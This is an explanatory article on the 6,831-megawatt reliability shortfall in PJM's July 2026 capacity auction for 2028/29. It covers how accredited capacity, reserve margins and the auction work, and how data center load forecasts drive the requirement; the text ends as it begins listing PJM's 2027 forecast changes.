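# The 6.8-gigawatt capacity shortfall in PJM, the largest US power grid

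## How PJM secures enough power plants for future years

On 14 July 2026 PJM Interconnection, which operates the largest power grid in the United States, announced that its latest auction had secured less generating capacity than its reliability standard calls for from June 2028 to May 2029. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the gap at 6,831 megawatts, a little over 4% of the requirement (a large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts). The shortfall caused no outages that day, because it compares capacity promised for a future year with a target that PJM sets in advance. PJM measures both in a specialized unit.

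### Who does what on the grid

PJM, which owns no power plants or power lines, serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It decides which plants run, keeps supply equal to demand, runs the wholesale markets where plant owners sell electricity, and estimates what the region will need years ahead.

For most of the 20th century, each utility built plants for its own customers and operated largely separately from other utilities, Josiah Neeley writes in *Low-Energy Fridays*, a newsletter from the R Street Institute, a think tank. Many plants sat idle most of the time, and customers could end up paying high prices while a cheaper source existed elsewhere. About 30 years ago, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power sales between states, wrote rules for independent organizations that would join many utilities into one market.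 Membership is voluntary, and these organizations now cover about two thirds of the country. One of them is PJM, whose initials come from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland.

Utilities still own the wires and deliver the power. In some PJM states they also own power plants, while elsewhere most plants belong to independent companies that depend on sales for their income. Power for homes and businesses is bought by a load-serving entity, which can be the local utility or a competing retail supplier. State utility commissions approve the rates that utilities charge their customers and, where utilities still own plants, decide whether they may build more. FERC must approve the rules of PJM's markets, so PJM cannot redesign an auction on its own. A separate firm, Monitoring Analytics, monitors those markets for abuses of market power.

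PJM therefore has a duty to plan for enough power plants, but it cannot build them or order anyone else to. It can, however, arrange payments to plants for being available.

### Why capacity has its own price

Electricity is sold by the megawatt-hour, so a plant earns money from it only when it runs. Some plants run only a few days a year, during a heat wave or deep freeze. The grid needs them on those days, but they may not earn enough to stay open. PJM's introductory page, *Capacity Market (RPM)*, compares the grid to a shopping mall that builds enough parking for its busiest day, though many of the spaces are empty the rest of the year.

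Capacity is a commitment to deliver power when the grid needs it, which power plant owners sell separately from the power itself. An owner who is paid for capacity but whose plant fails to perform in an emergency owes a penalty. PJM requires every load-serving entity, meaning a company that supplies electricity to customers, to have enough capacity for its customers' demand plus a reserve. The entity can own plants, sign contracts with other owners, pay customers to cut their use on request (known as demand response), or rely on PJM's capacity auctions. Separate markets that run daily and almost minute by minute set the price of the electricity itself.

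### How PJM works out how much it needs

PJM first forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year, the twelve months from 1 June to 31 May for which it buys capacity. It then adds a reserve, because the weather may be worse than expected and some plants will be out of order.

PJM sets the size of the reserve using a planning rule usually known as the one-in-ten standard, which says that supply should fall short of demand on no more than one day in ten years on average, or 0.1 days a year. The rule counts only days, so a one-hour shortage of a few megawatts counts the same as a ten-hour shortage of several thousand megawatts within a single day.

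To find out what it takes to meet the rule, PJM simulates the delivery year many thousands of times, using a method described in its manual on resource adequacy (PJM, 2024). It models hourly demand under the weather of each year since 1993, shifting the dates so that a cold snap can fall on a weekday or a weekend. It models plant performance from records since 2012. For a very cold simulated day, it draws plant breakdowns from days with similar weather, so that failures and high demand can coincide, as they do in reality. In the manual's example, 30 weather years, 13 date shifts and 100 draws of plant performance give 39,000 equally likely years. PJM counts the days with at least one hour of shortage in each simulated year and averages the counts. It then scales demand up or down until the average is 0.1, which gives the highest peak that the expected fleet can serve while just meeting the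 standard.

PJM calculates the required reserve margin from that result. The margin is the percentage by which installed capacity, the full output that plants can produce, must exceed the forecast peak. For the 2027/28 delivery year, PJM (2025) assumed a fleet with 198,379 megawatts of installed capacity and found that it could serve a peak of 163,224 megawatts, which made the fleet 21.5% larger than the peak. PJM subtracted 1.5 percentage points for emergency help from neighboring grids, leaving a required margin of 20.0%.

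### Accredited capacity

Installed megawatts are a poor measure of what a plant is worth in an emergency. Solar panels produce nothing on a winter night, and gas plants can freeze or lose their fuel supply. PJM therefore buys and sells accredited capacity, which the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities, describes as a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably it should perform when the system is most at risk. (PJM's own term is unforced capacity, or UCAP.)

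PJM calculates the rating with the same simulations. It adds a small amount of imaginary capacity that never fails, say 100 megawatts, and measures how much the expected shortage falls. Then it replaces that capacity with 100 megawatts of a real type of plant and measures again. If the real plants reduce the shortage by 79% as much as the imaginary capacity did, their rating is 79%, and an owner with 100 megawatts installed can normally sell about 79.

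PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives that rating to the gas turbine PJM uses as its reference plant. Four months later, PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) rated the same kind of turbine at 76%. Ratings change from year to year because they depend on the rest of the fleet and on when demand is highest.

With an average rating for the whole fleet, PJM can state its target in accredited megawatts. This target is the reliability requirement:

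reliability requirement = forecast peak × (1 + required reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

A hypothetical grid with a forecast peak of 1,000 megawatts and a required reserve margin of 20% needs 1,000 × 1.20 = 1,200 megawatts of installed capacity. If the average accreditation factor is 78.3%, the reliability requirement is 1,200 × 0.783 = 939.6, or about 940 accredited megawatts.

The requirement is 60 megawatts lower than the peak, but the plants are still meant to serve all of the demand. The full 1,200 megawatts of capacity is still there, and most of it can run on an ordinary hot afternoon. The accredited total is much lower because each rating measures what one more plant of a given type would add in the worst hours. Plants of the same type tend to fail together, since the cold that stops one gas plant often stops the next, so an additional plant helps less than the existing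 ones do on average. The ratings therefore add up to less than the fleet as a whole can deliver.

Up to 2024/25, PJM discounted plants only for their average rate of unexpected breakdowns, about 5%, and the requirement of 164,108 megawatts was well above the peak of 150,640. PJM switched to its present method the following year. According to its *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters*, the forecast peak rose to 153,883 megawatts and the required reserve margin rose from 14.7% to 17.8%, yet the requirement fell to 144,450 megawatts. The grid needed more plants than before, but the requirement is measured in discounted megawatts, and the new method credited each plant with fewer of them.

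Megawatt figures from different sources are comparable only if they all measure accredited capacity or all measure installed capacity. Filling a gap of 79 accredited megawatts takes about 100 megawatts of new gas turbines, or rather more of solar panels. A general rise in accreditation ratings increases both the capacity requirement and the supply that counts toward it.

Analysts disagree about how good the model is. PJM's board hired the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics to review it. In December 2025 the firm called the accreditation method sound and in line with industry practice, but suggested 14 improvements. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt PJM's reserve study for *Full of Cold Air* and were much more critical. They estimated that the study's errors cost PJM's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to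 the rebuilt model, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison.

### The base auction

PJM makes its main purchase for each delivery year in the base auction (formally the Base Residual Auction). The auction normally takes place in May, three years ahead, which gives developers some time to build. A series of delays has compressed the schedule, and the July 2026 auction came only about 23 months before the delivery year. The next one, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026, and PJM has been aiming to return to the three-year lead in May 2027.

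Once the requirement is set, PJM draws a demand curve, which shows how much it will pay for each possible quantity of capacity. The curve slopes so that the price changes more gradually with supply. With a single fixed target, the price could collapse if supply were one megawatt over and would jump to the maximum if it were one megawatt short. The slope also gives some value to reserves beyond the target and reduces what a large owner can gain by holding plants back.

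PJM (2026) set out the current curve in the August draft of its capacity market manual. To calculate the maximum price, PJM takes 115% of the estimated yearly cost of a new gas turbine, subtracts three quarters of what the turbine should earn from selling electricity and related services, and divides the result by the turbine's accreditation rating. (If the subtraction leaves very little, a minimum of 20% of the cost applies.) The price stays at this maximum until supply reaches 99% of the reliability requirement, then slopes down to half the maximum at 101.5% and to zero at 106%. A temporary price ceiling and floor, called the price collar, currently overrides parts of the curve.

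Sellers then submit offers, each stating a quantity and the lowest price the seller will accept. Owners of existing plants in the region must take part unless PJM grants an exception. Demand response providers and developers of new plants can choose whether to take part, but a developer who has formally notified PJM that it will make an offer must do so. Where a few large suppliers could push up the price, PJM limits the prices that owners of existing plants can offer.

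PJM's software accepts the cheapest combination of offers that satisfies the curve, and every seller it accepts receives the same clearing price. In the invented grid, the requirement is 940 megawatts, so the curve starts to fall at about 930, reaches half its maximum at 954 and hits zero at 996. Suppose the maximum price is $400 per megawatt-day. Owners offer 900 megawatts at $50 or less, mostly from plants that will stay open anyway, and the owner of an old plant offers another 60 at $300. The curve passes through $300 at about 942 megawatts, so PJM buys that amount, including 42 megawatts from the old plant. It pays $300 for every megawatt, even those offered at $50 or less.

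Now suppose the old plant has closed. Sellers offer only 900 megawatts, and the supply line ends before it meets the demand curve, which is still flat at its maximum price. PJM's rules then extend the supply line straight up to the curve, which sets the price at $400. PJM buys all 900 megawatts, 40 short of its requirement, and pays the maximum price although no seller asked for more than $50. PJM would not have bought more capacity in that auction if the maximum had been higher, but a higher maximum might have persuaded someone to build a plant for a later one.

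One price covers the whole region as long as transmission lines can carry power to where people need it. Where they can't, a zone (one utility's area or a group of them) can have a higher price. In July 2026, all of PJM cleared at the same price, $325 per megawatt-day.

At $325 a day, one accredited megawatt earns about $118,600 over a year. A gas turbine with 100 megawatts installed and a 79% rating would receive about $9.4 million for the delivery year, in addition to its revenue from selling electricity. PJM collects the money from load-serving entities according to their share of the region's capacity needs. On the invented grid, a supplier whose customers make up a tenth of demand would owe for 94 megawatts, about $11.1 million at the July price. A supplier that also owns plants gets some or all of that back by selling their capacity.

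### Capacity from outside the auction

Some utilities opt out of the capacity auction through the Fixed Resource Requirement. Each gives PJM a plan showing that it owns or has under contract enough capacity to cover its customers. The required quantity is fixed and does not vary with price along a sloping demand curve, and the utility does not pay the auction price for those customers' capacity. PJM subtracts these utilities' share from the reliability requirement before the auction, then adds their capacity back when it reports whether the whole region has enough.

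Utilities using this option accounted for 32,052 accredited megawatts of the requirement in 2024/25 and committed about 10,900 for 2028/29. Most of the drop came in 2025/26, when the zone of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, returned to the auction.

### Top-up auctions

PJM makes its largest purchase for a delivery year in the base auction, but it can buy more later. Its rules provide for three smaller auctions, normally 20, 10 and 3 months before the year begins. Owners who can no longer deliver what they sold can buy replacements in these auctions, and developers can offer projects that were not ready for the base auction. Before each one, PJM recalculates the reliability requirement using a new forecast of peak demand. If the requirement has gone up, PJM tries to buy more, and if it has gone down, PJM can sell some of its commitments back. PJM also bids again if the base auction ended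 more than 500 megawatts short, for an amount that depends on the new forecast.

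## How the July 2026 auction came up 6,831 megawatts short

In the July auction, PJM bought 138,317.8 megawatts of accredited capacity for 2028/29. Utilities that supply their own capacity committed another 10,863.8 megawatts, bringing the total to 149,181.6. That is 6,831.3 megawatts below the reliability requirement of 156,012.9.

The requirement is based on a forecast of demand in 2028, and utilities have lowered their forecasts since July. In early November, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts in the special purchase it is planning to fill the gap. PJM is still checking the new numbers. Twelve utilities presented their requests for data centers and other large users on 29 September, according to *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process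 of Vetting Large Load Requests* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026), and the next full forecast is due in January 2027 (PJM, 2026). As of early December 2026, the auction's 6,831-megawatt shortfall is probably much too high as an estimate of what the region will lack in 2028.

### The gap as a reserve margin

PJM also describes the shortfall as a reserve margin of 14.7% against a target of 20%. This is the same gap in installed megawatts. PJM used a forecast peak of 165,953.5 megawatts, so a 20% margin calls for plants with a combined full output of about 199,144 megawatts. To estimate how much of that it has secured, PJM divides the accredited total by the average rating of the fleet, about 78.34%:

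149,181.6 ÷ 0.7834 ≈ 190,428 installed megawatts

That is 14.7% above the forecast peak and about 8,716 megawatts below the target. So 6,831 and 8,716 are both correct, and the larger number does not mean that the problem has grown. (PJM's report also contains a margin of 14.4%, which leaves out the self-supplying utilities and their customers.)

PJM could not have closed the gap by accepting more offers. Sellers offered 139,594.6 accredited megawatts, only 1,276.8 more than PJM bought. Nearly all of the difference comes from 1,200 megawatts offered only for the winter. PJM buys capacity for the whole year, so it must pair each winter offer with a summer one. It matched 330 megawatts with summer offers and could not buy the other 870. It rejected only 77 megawatts of year-round offers, which were priced above the $325 ceiling.

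Some plants in the region were never on offer. PJM counted 202,288 installed megawatts that could have gone into the auction or into a self-supplying utility's plan. Of these, owners had committed 2,334 to buyers outside PJM, and another 6,203 were excused or missing for other reasons, such as not being available for the full year. Only 279 installed megawatts were missing even though their owners had a duty to offer them, down from 1,004 in the previous auction. PJM bars those megawatts from serving as capacity in 2028/29, and both PJM and the market monitor can investigate whether an owner withheld them to raise the price.

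### Why the requirement rose by 3,613 megawatts

PJM secured more capacity in July 2026 than in its previous base auction, held in December 2025 for 2027/28. The gap still widened a little, because the requirement rose faster. This is how the two auctions compare, in accredited megawatts except for the first two rows:

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (megawatts of demand) | 164,579 | 165,954 | +1,375 |
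| Multiplier | 0.926 | 0.9401 | +0.0141 |
| Reliability requirement | 152,400 | 156,013 | +3,613 |
| Bought in the auction | 134,478 | 138,318 | +3,840 |
| Committed by self-supplying utilities | 11,299 | 10,864 | −435 |
| Total secured | 145,777 | 149,182 | +3,405 |
| Gap | 6,623 | 6,831 | +208 |

The multiplier is the part of the requirement formula that combines the reserve margin with the average accreditation rating. Both the peak and the multiplier went up, and it is possible to separate their effects:

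- higher forecast peak: 1,374.5 × 0.926 ≈ 1,273 megawatts
- higher multiplier: 165,953.5 × 0.0141 ≈ 2,340 megawatts

Demand growth, which PJM attributes largely to additional large loads, accounts for only about 35% of the increase in the requirement, and the multiplier accounts for the rest.

The required reserve margin was 20% in both auctions, but the average rating rose from 77.20%, the figure in PJM's *2027/2028 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025), to about 78.34%. PJM's chief operating officer, Stu Bresler, attributed the increase to plants' better performance in recent periods of winter stress and a slightly lower load forecast, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

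The higher rating also raised the counted supply, so the shortfall barely changed. PJM secured 190,428 installed megawatts, and the change from 77.20% to 78.34% raised their accredited total by roughly 2,200 megawatts, nearly as much as it raised the requirement. At the old average rating, the same gap of 8,716 installed megawatts would have come to about 6,730 accredited megawatts, only 100 less than the published figure.

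A change in the forecast has no such counterpart on the supply side. Each megawatt that PJM takes off the forecast peak lowers the requirement by 0.94 megawatts and leaves the purchased capacity where it was. With the margin and the ratings unchanged, a forecast about 7,270 megawatts lower, or 4.4%, would remove the whole gap. This is why the utilities' revisions matter so much. (In practice a different forecast also shifts the ratings somewhat.)

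### Two figures for demand growth

PJM's planning documents show forecast peak demand rising by 1,374.5 megawatts between the two auctions. But PJM (2026) gave the increase as approximately 2,000 megawatts in its 14 July press release, and most news coverage used that number.

The press release refers to the "RPM" peak. RPM is PJM's abbreviation for its capacity market, so the number appears to cover only customers whose capacity comes through the auction. The arithmetic is consistent with this. Self-supplying utilities committed 11,299 accredited megawatts for 2027/28 and 10,864 for 2028/29. Dividing each figure by that year's multiplier gives a peak for their customers of about 12,200 megawatts in the first year and 11,560 in the second, a drop of about 650 megawatts. If the region's peak rose by 1,375 megawatts while the self-supplied part fell by 650, the peak for everyone else must have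 risen by about 2,020.

On this reading, around a third of the 2,000 megawatts is demand that moved from the utilities' own plans into PJM's auction. It adds to what PJM has to buy but not to the total demand on the grid. The right figure for growth in the region's demand is 1,375 megawatts.

### Where the extra supply came from

Total secured capacity rose by about 3,400 megawatts, but very little of the increase was new capacity. PJM bought 525 accredited megawatts from new generators and upgrades, down from 774 in December 2025. New generators accounted for 317 of the 525, and upgrades to existing or planned generators for the other 208.

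The largest change was in natural gas, with plants committing 5,639 more accredited megawatts than in the previous auction. PJM told Power Magazine that roughly 2,800 of these came from higher ratings for the same plants and another 2,000 from coal plants that are switching to gas. Upgrades to existing gas plants added about 180, and the rest came from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. Coal fell by 2,941 megawatts, partly because of retirements and partly because of the same conversions, so most of the 2,000 megawatts from converted plants had previously been counted as coal and was not new supply.

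Other resources changed less. Solar rose by 651 megawatts, batteries and hybrid plants by 273, and nuclear by 125. Wind fell by 114 megawatts. Demand response fell by 277 megawatts, even though customers could earn close to the highest price in the market's history for agreeing to cut their use.

The shortfall surprised few people who follow the market. Before the auction, Aurora Energy Research (2026), a consulting firm, predicted a shortfall of 5.8 gigawatts (one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), about 1 gigawatt less than the actual shortfall. It expected changes in accreditation to add nearly 6 gigawatts of counted supply, far more than new plants would.

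### The first shortfall, in December 2025

The July auction was the second in a row to fall short. Before December 2025, the region as a whole had never missed its requirement in a base auction.

Demand played a much larger part in that first shortfall. The requirement for 2027/28 was 6,295 megawatts higher than for the year before, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). The forecast peak rose by 5,250 megawatts, again largely because of large loads, and the multiplier rose from 0.917 to 0.926. By the same calculation as for July, demand accounted for about 4,810 megawatts of the increase and the multiplier for about 1,480. This time, most of the change in the multiplier reflected a real need for more plants, since PJM had raised the required reserve margin from 19.1% to 20%.

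Supply barely grew. The power plants that PJM selected added up to about 1,400 fewer accredited megawatts than a year earlier, while demand response grew by nearly 1,800. That growth came from a higher rating, as companies' offers to cut demand fell slightly when measured in installed megawatts. PJM raised the rating for demand response from 69% to 92%, largely because it had started to require that demand response be available in every hour of the year and had changed how it calculates customers' winter demand.

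PJM has published two figures for the December gap. The auction report gives it as 6,623.2 megawatts. Two months later, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) put it at 6,517. The difference is 106.5 megawatts of price-responsive demand, which means customers who have committed to use less power automatically when prices are high. PJM counts such a commitment as a reduction in the requirement. The December figure of 6,623 leaves that reduction out, and the February figure takes it off:

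6,623.2 − 106.5 = 6,516.7

Nobody offered price-responsive demand in July 2026, so that auction has only one shortfall figure, 6,831 megawatts. This is about 315 megawatts more than the comparable December figure of 6,517, which subtracts price-responsive demand. The table above shows a difference of 208 megawatts because it uses the original December figure. The same 106.5 megawatts explain why PJM says its auction purchases grew by 3,733 megawatts, although the difference between the published totals is 3,840.

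PJM wrote the February report because its rules require an investigation whenever a base auction ends more than one percentage point below the target margin. In it, PJM identifies the demand forecast, and data centers in particular, as the main cause. PJM had already trimmed its near-term forecast in January 2026. Jefferies analysts quoted by Utility Dive that month attributed the cuts to project delays rather than weak demand. They expected the shortfalls in the next two auctions to be 3 to 4 gigawatts smaller as a result, but not to disappear.

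### Prices and reserves over five auctions

The price of capacity rose steeply before the two shortfalls. The figures below, from PJM, show the region's main capacity price per accredited megawatt per day and a reserve margin that includes self-supplying utilities.

| Delivery year | Price | Reserve margin | Price × capacity bought | Shortfall (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | $2.2 billion | none |
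| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | $14.7 billion | none |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 18.9% | $16.1 billion | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 14.9% | $16.4 billion | 6,517 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 14.7% | $16.4 billion | 6,831 |

The price fell from $333.44 to $325, but both were the maximum allowed under the price collar, so the fall does not mean that capacity had become less scarce. PJM calculates the maximum by dividing $256.75 per installed megawatt by the rating of its reference gas turbine, which rose from 77% to 79%. For 2029/30 the rating is 76%, which raises the maximum to $337.83.

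The totals in the fourth column are larger than what customers pay as a result of the auction, because some suppliers own plants or have signed contracts at other prices. The totals also leave out the missing 6,831 megawatts, which would have added about $0.8 billion at $325 per megawatt per day.

### Which parts of the grid are short

PJM calculated the 6,831-megawatt shortfall by comparing total capacity with a single requirement for the whole region. It does not divide the gap among utilities or states. The price was also the same in every zone, at $325.

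In an ordinary auction, price differences between zones would give some idea of where capacity is scarcest. But the ceiling applies to each zone as well as to the region, so once the regional price reaches it, no zone can go higher, however scarce its capacity. According to Power Magazine, Bresler acknowledged after the auction that the collar keeps prices from reflecting local conditions.

PJM therefore also simulated the auction without the collar, using the same offers. The price came to $554.72 everywhere except in the zone of Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), the utility for Chicago and the rest of northern Illinois, where it was $776.69. Owners might have made different offers without a ceiling, so these prices are only rough indications of what would have happened. They do suggest that northern Illinois was the only place where local scarcity would have changed the price.

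The reason is the import limits that PJM calculates before each auction. For each zone, PJM estimates how much power the zone would need to import in an emergency to meet its reliability standard, and how much the transmission lines could deliver. For 2028/29, the amount the lines can bring into the ComEd zone fell by nearly 60%, which PJM attributes to plant closures, higher demand and changes on neighboring grids.

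| Area | Bought for 2028/29 (accredited megawatts) | Import limit compared with 2027/28 | Price without the collar, in PJM's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComEd (northern Illinois) | 20,919 | down nearly 60% | $776.69 |
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 21,246 | slightly lower | $554.72 |
| Mid-Atlantic area | 53,458 | down 56% | $554.72 |

The Mid-Atlantic area in this table is a group of zones covering New Jersey, Delaware, Washington, DC, and most of Maryland and Pennsylvania. Its import limit fell by 1,695 megawatts, mainly because important transmission upgrades are running late, most of them in Dominion's territory. After the December auction, PJM had cited one of these delayed projects, a high-voltage line between Chanceford and Doubs, as a major reason for lower limits in the Mid-Atlantic, in Dominion's zone, and around Baltimore and Washington.

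A zone can be at risk even if its import limit barely fell. Dominion's limit fell only slightly, but it was already low. In certain emergencies, Dominion's zone and the Baltimore–Washington area could not import enough power to meet their projected reliability needs, even if plants elsewhere had power to spare. ComEd's limit fell much further but was still above what the zone would need. The simulated prices and the import limits therefore indicate problems in different zones. The prices depend on what the lines can carry, but also on how much capacity owners offered in each zone and what they asked for it.

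These limits have already changed again for the next auction. PJM reported in September 2026 that ComEd's limit had dropped a further 68%, partly because of new data center demand, and was now roughly an eighth of its level two auctions earlier. ComEd has joined Dominion on the list of zones that could not import enough power in some emergencies. Baltimore and Washington have come off the list because of a new substation and a new line from Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania to Graceton in Maryland.

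Better transmission lines would help areas with surplus power as well as areas that are short of it, according to Clara Summers, who runs a PJM campaign for the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group. She told Utility Dive (*PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026) that electricity prices in northern Illinois had fallen below zero the previous winter because plants there produced more power than the lines could carry away.

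Data center demand is also unevenly spread. PJM's region has the world's largest concentration of data centers, centered in Northern Virginia, in Dominion's zone. When it published its 2024 forecast, PJM still treated the growth there as a local problem. In February 2026, PJM said the growth was spreading across its entire region, where data centers used more than 7% of all electricity. A chart of data center load in PJM's review of forecast accuracy (2026) lists Dominion first, then American Electric Power, whose zone reaches from Indiana and Ohio into Virginia, and then ComEd.

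The shortfall applies even to customers far from any data center, because PJM combined the demand forecasts for areas such as Northern Virginia and Delaware into one regional peak and set a single requirement from it.

### How the result became "6.8 gigawatts short"

PJM said in a subheading of its press release that cleared capacity was 6,831 megawatts short of the reliability requirement. News outlets rounded the number to 6.8 gigawatts and often left out the reliability requirement. S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap* (2026), for instance, states the comparison correctly in its opening paragraph, but its list of highlights, just above, has only "Capacity falls short by 6.8 gigawatts".

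A few reports also confused installed capacity with accredited capacity. Utility Dive described a shortfall of roughly 6.8 gigawatts below the 20% reserve margin, but that margin measures installed capacity, and the gap against it is 8.7 gigawatts. Power Magazine gave the correct shortfall, but its total for committed capacity, 152,083 megawatts, would imply a gap of about 3,930 megawatts. It had added 13,766 megawatts of installed capacity from self-supplying utilities to the accredited capacity from the auction.

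The region was not short of capacity when PJM announced the result. The delivery year was then 2026/27, and the base auction for that year had met its requirement. The first year with a shortfall begins in June 2027, and the year covered by the July 2026 auction begins in June 2028. Even for that later year, PJM has secured more installed capacity than it expects people to need at the peak. The shortfall is in the reserve, and PJM wrote in its press release that it might still serve all demand, with "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk".

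The shortfalls for 2027/28 and 2028/29 can't be added together to get a 13-gigawatt gap, because PJM buys capacity separately for each delivery year and most of the plants that sold it for the first year sold it again for the second. A new plant that opens in time for 2027/28 and stays in the market reduces both shortfalls.

When PJM asked FERC at the end of July to approve its special purchase of new capacity, it proposed the 6,831-megawatt shortfall as the initial target, with deductions for new plants that buyers had already secured through contracts, according to a PJM fact sheet (2026). The forecast behind that number is also disputed. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor urged PJM in November to postpone the December auction for 2029/30 until it had taken data centers out of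 the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

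## The data center forecasts behind the shortfall

PJM builds its demand forecast in two parts. A model projects ordinary growth from measures such as local industrial activity and the number of electric vehicles. PJM then adds "large-load adjustments" for big new users that utilities know about and the model would miss. Most of these users are data centers that have not been built yet. The adjustments are the least certain part of the forecast. Each megawatt they added to the forecast peak raised the July requirement by 0.94 accredited megawatts.

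The additions for 2028 now look too high. Utilities lowered their estimates in the autumn of 2026, and PJM plans to publish a new forecast in January 2027. But its next base auction, for 2029/30, opens on 9 December and still uses the old forecast. Consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone the auction, and FERC had not ruled as of 4 December.

### From a connection request to the reliability requirement

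A developer who wants to build a data center asks the local utility for a connection. PJM has no queue of its own for these requests, as PJM Inside Lines explained in September, so it relies on utilities and other load-serving entities to report them. PJM asks for these reports each July, receives them in September, evaluates them through the autumn, and publishes its forecast in January.

The July auction used the forecast of January 2026. Mooney (2025), in *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*, set out how PJM vetted the requests for it:

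1. PJM sorted the projects by contract. It labeled a project "firm" if the utility had an obligation to serve it or a construction commitment was in place. Only firm projects could affect capacity auctions.
2. It spread each data center's growth over at least 36 months, because a new site takes years to reach full demand.
3. It assumed that a site would use 70% of the capacity it had asked for, unless the utility could support a different figure.
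4. It took out projects that the economic model already covered, such as an electric vehicle battery plant in northern Illinois.

For most utilities, PJM counted the remaining "non-firm" projects at zero before 2030 and at half their size after that. The total was still far above what national projections of data center growth could support, so PJM scaled it down again.

Suppose a hypothetical data center requests 300 megawatts, has a firm contract and opens in June 2027. PJM would assume that it eventually uses 70% of its request, or 210 megawatts. If its demand grows steadily over three years, it will use about 70 megawatts in June 2028 and the full 210 in June 2030. Data centers run day and night, so nearly all of this demand counts toward the peak. At July's multiplier, the site would add about 66 accredited megawatts to the requirement for 2028/29 and 197 at full size. The same project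 without a contract would add nothing until 2030, and then at most about half as much.

PJM made an exception for American Electric Power, accepting all its non-firm requests because the utility had already cut them to less than half of what developers had asked for. It also let Dominion use its own figures for growth and usage after checking them against past demand. The four Exelon utilities on Mooney's list, which include ComEd, had assumed that their data centers would take five or eight years to reach full demand.

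### Why the requests add up to too much

A developer can ask several utilities to connect the same project and build only where the terms are best. Each utility sees only its own request and may report it in good faith, so a 300-megawatt project reported by three utilities can add 900 megawatts to the total. Only PJM receives all the reports, but it couldn't easily spot the repeats because confidentiality agreements between utilities and their customers could keep the details from it. In February 2026, PJM proposed that utilities make sure their agreements allow sharing.

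Other requests are speculative, because a developer may want to secure a place on the grid before it has a tenant, a permit or financing. Utilities also disagreed about when such a project was certain enough to report. In October 2025 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential utility customers, complained that utilities used "widely varying standards" and that outsiders often could not find out what they were. It added that the combined requests far exceeded recent national forecasts of data center construction over the next five years.

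PJM's managers had also been warning that utilities' forecasts had grown to irrational levels, according to Bloomberg's *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026). A commentary in RTO Insider called the doubtful projects "phantom loads" and pointed out that if PJM buys capacity for a data center that never opens, everyone else pays for it.

PJM's discounts only partly address these problems. The contract test removes most speculative projects from the near-term forecast, and the national comparison limits the total for later years. But a firm contract doesn't guarantee that a data center will open on time, and a developer could in principle sign contracts for more sites than it will use.

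### The forecasts from January 2025 to August 2026

PJM's projections moved in two directions over this period. The near-term numbers fell while the long-term ones rose.

| Published | Projection |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Summer peak rises by about 70 gigawatts in 15 years, to 220 |
| November 2025 | Data center demand grows by up to about 30 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030 |
| January 2026 | Summer peak reaches about 222 gigawatts by 2036, but the 2028 peak is 4.4 gigawatts lower than in the previous forecast |
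| August 2026 | Data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 |

The first figure appears in *Planning*, a chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report. For comparison, PJM's highest summer peak on record is 165 gigawatts, set in 2006. The 30-gigawatt estimate comes from Mooney's vetting. PJM's region had about 40% of US data centers in 2025. PJM compared the utilities' requests with published projections from consulting firms and others to judge how much growth was plausible.

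The 70-gigawatt figure from January 2025 is growth in the region's whole summer peak. The later 70-gigawatt figure, which *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) attributes to PJM, covers only data centers.

In its January 2026 forecast, PJM lowered its projected summer peak by 2,564 megawatts for 2026, 4,414 for 2028 and 1,630 for 2031, according to Power Magazine. PJM attributed the reductions to a weaker economic outlook, fewer electric vehicles and stricter vetting of large loads. Vetting accounted for about half of the 2026 reduction. Large loads lowered that year's figure by 0.7%, the economy by 0.5% and electric vehicles by 0.1%, according to the American Public Power Association. Bloomberg's report focused on the vetting because some projects in the previous forecast had no firm contracts.

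Large changes in the forecasts for individual utilities also offset each other in the regional total. PJM raised its 2031 forecast for the ComEd zone by 3.7 gigawatts and lowered the one for American Electric Power by the same amount, Utility Dive reported.

The revision lowered PJM's forecast for summer 2027 by about 4,000 megawatts, which immediately shrank the first shortfall, for 2027/28. Multiplied by 0.926, that cut takes about 3,700 megawatts off the capacity requirement and reduces the shortfall from 6,623 megawatts to about 2,900. Utility Dive put the remaining shortfall at 2.6 gigawatts. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* suggested that the deficit could become a surplus by 2027, and took this as a reason to doubt talk of a crisis. A surplus would also require other changes, such as better accreditation ratings, because the lower forecast doesn't close the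 gap by itself.

PJM revised its 2028/29 forecast before the auction, so the 6,831-megawatt shortfall already reflects the revision. If PJM had kept its older forecast, the shortfall would have been about 11,000 megawatts.

### What PJM changed for the 2027 forecast

PJM rewrote its guidelines in the first half of 2026, and the 12 utilities that presented requests on 29 September were the first to use them. PJM's *Manual 19* (2026) describes four main changes.

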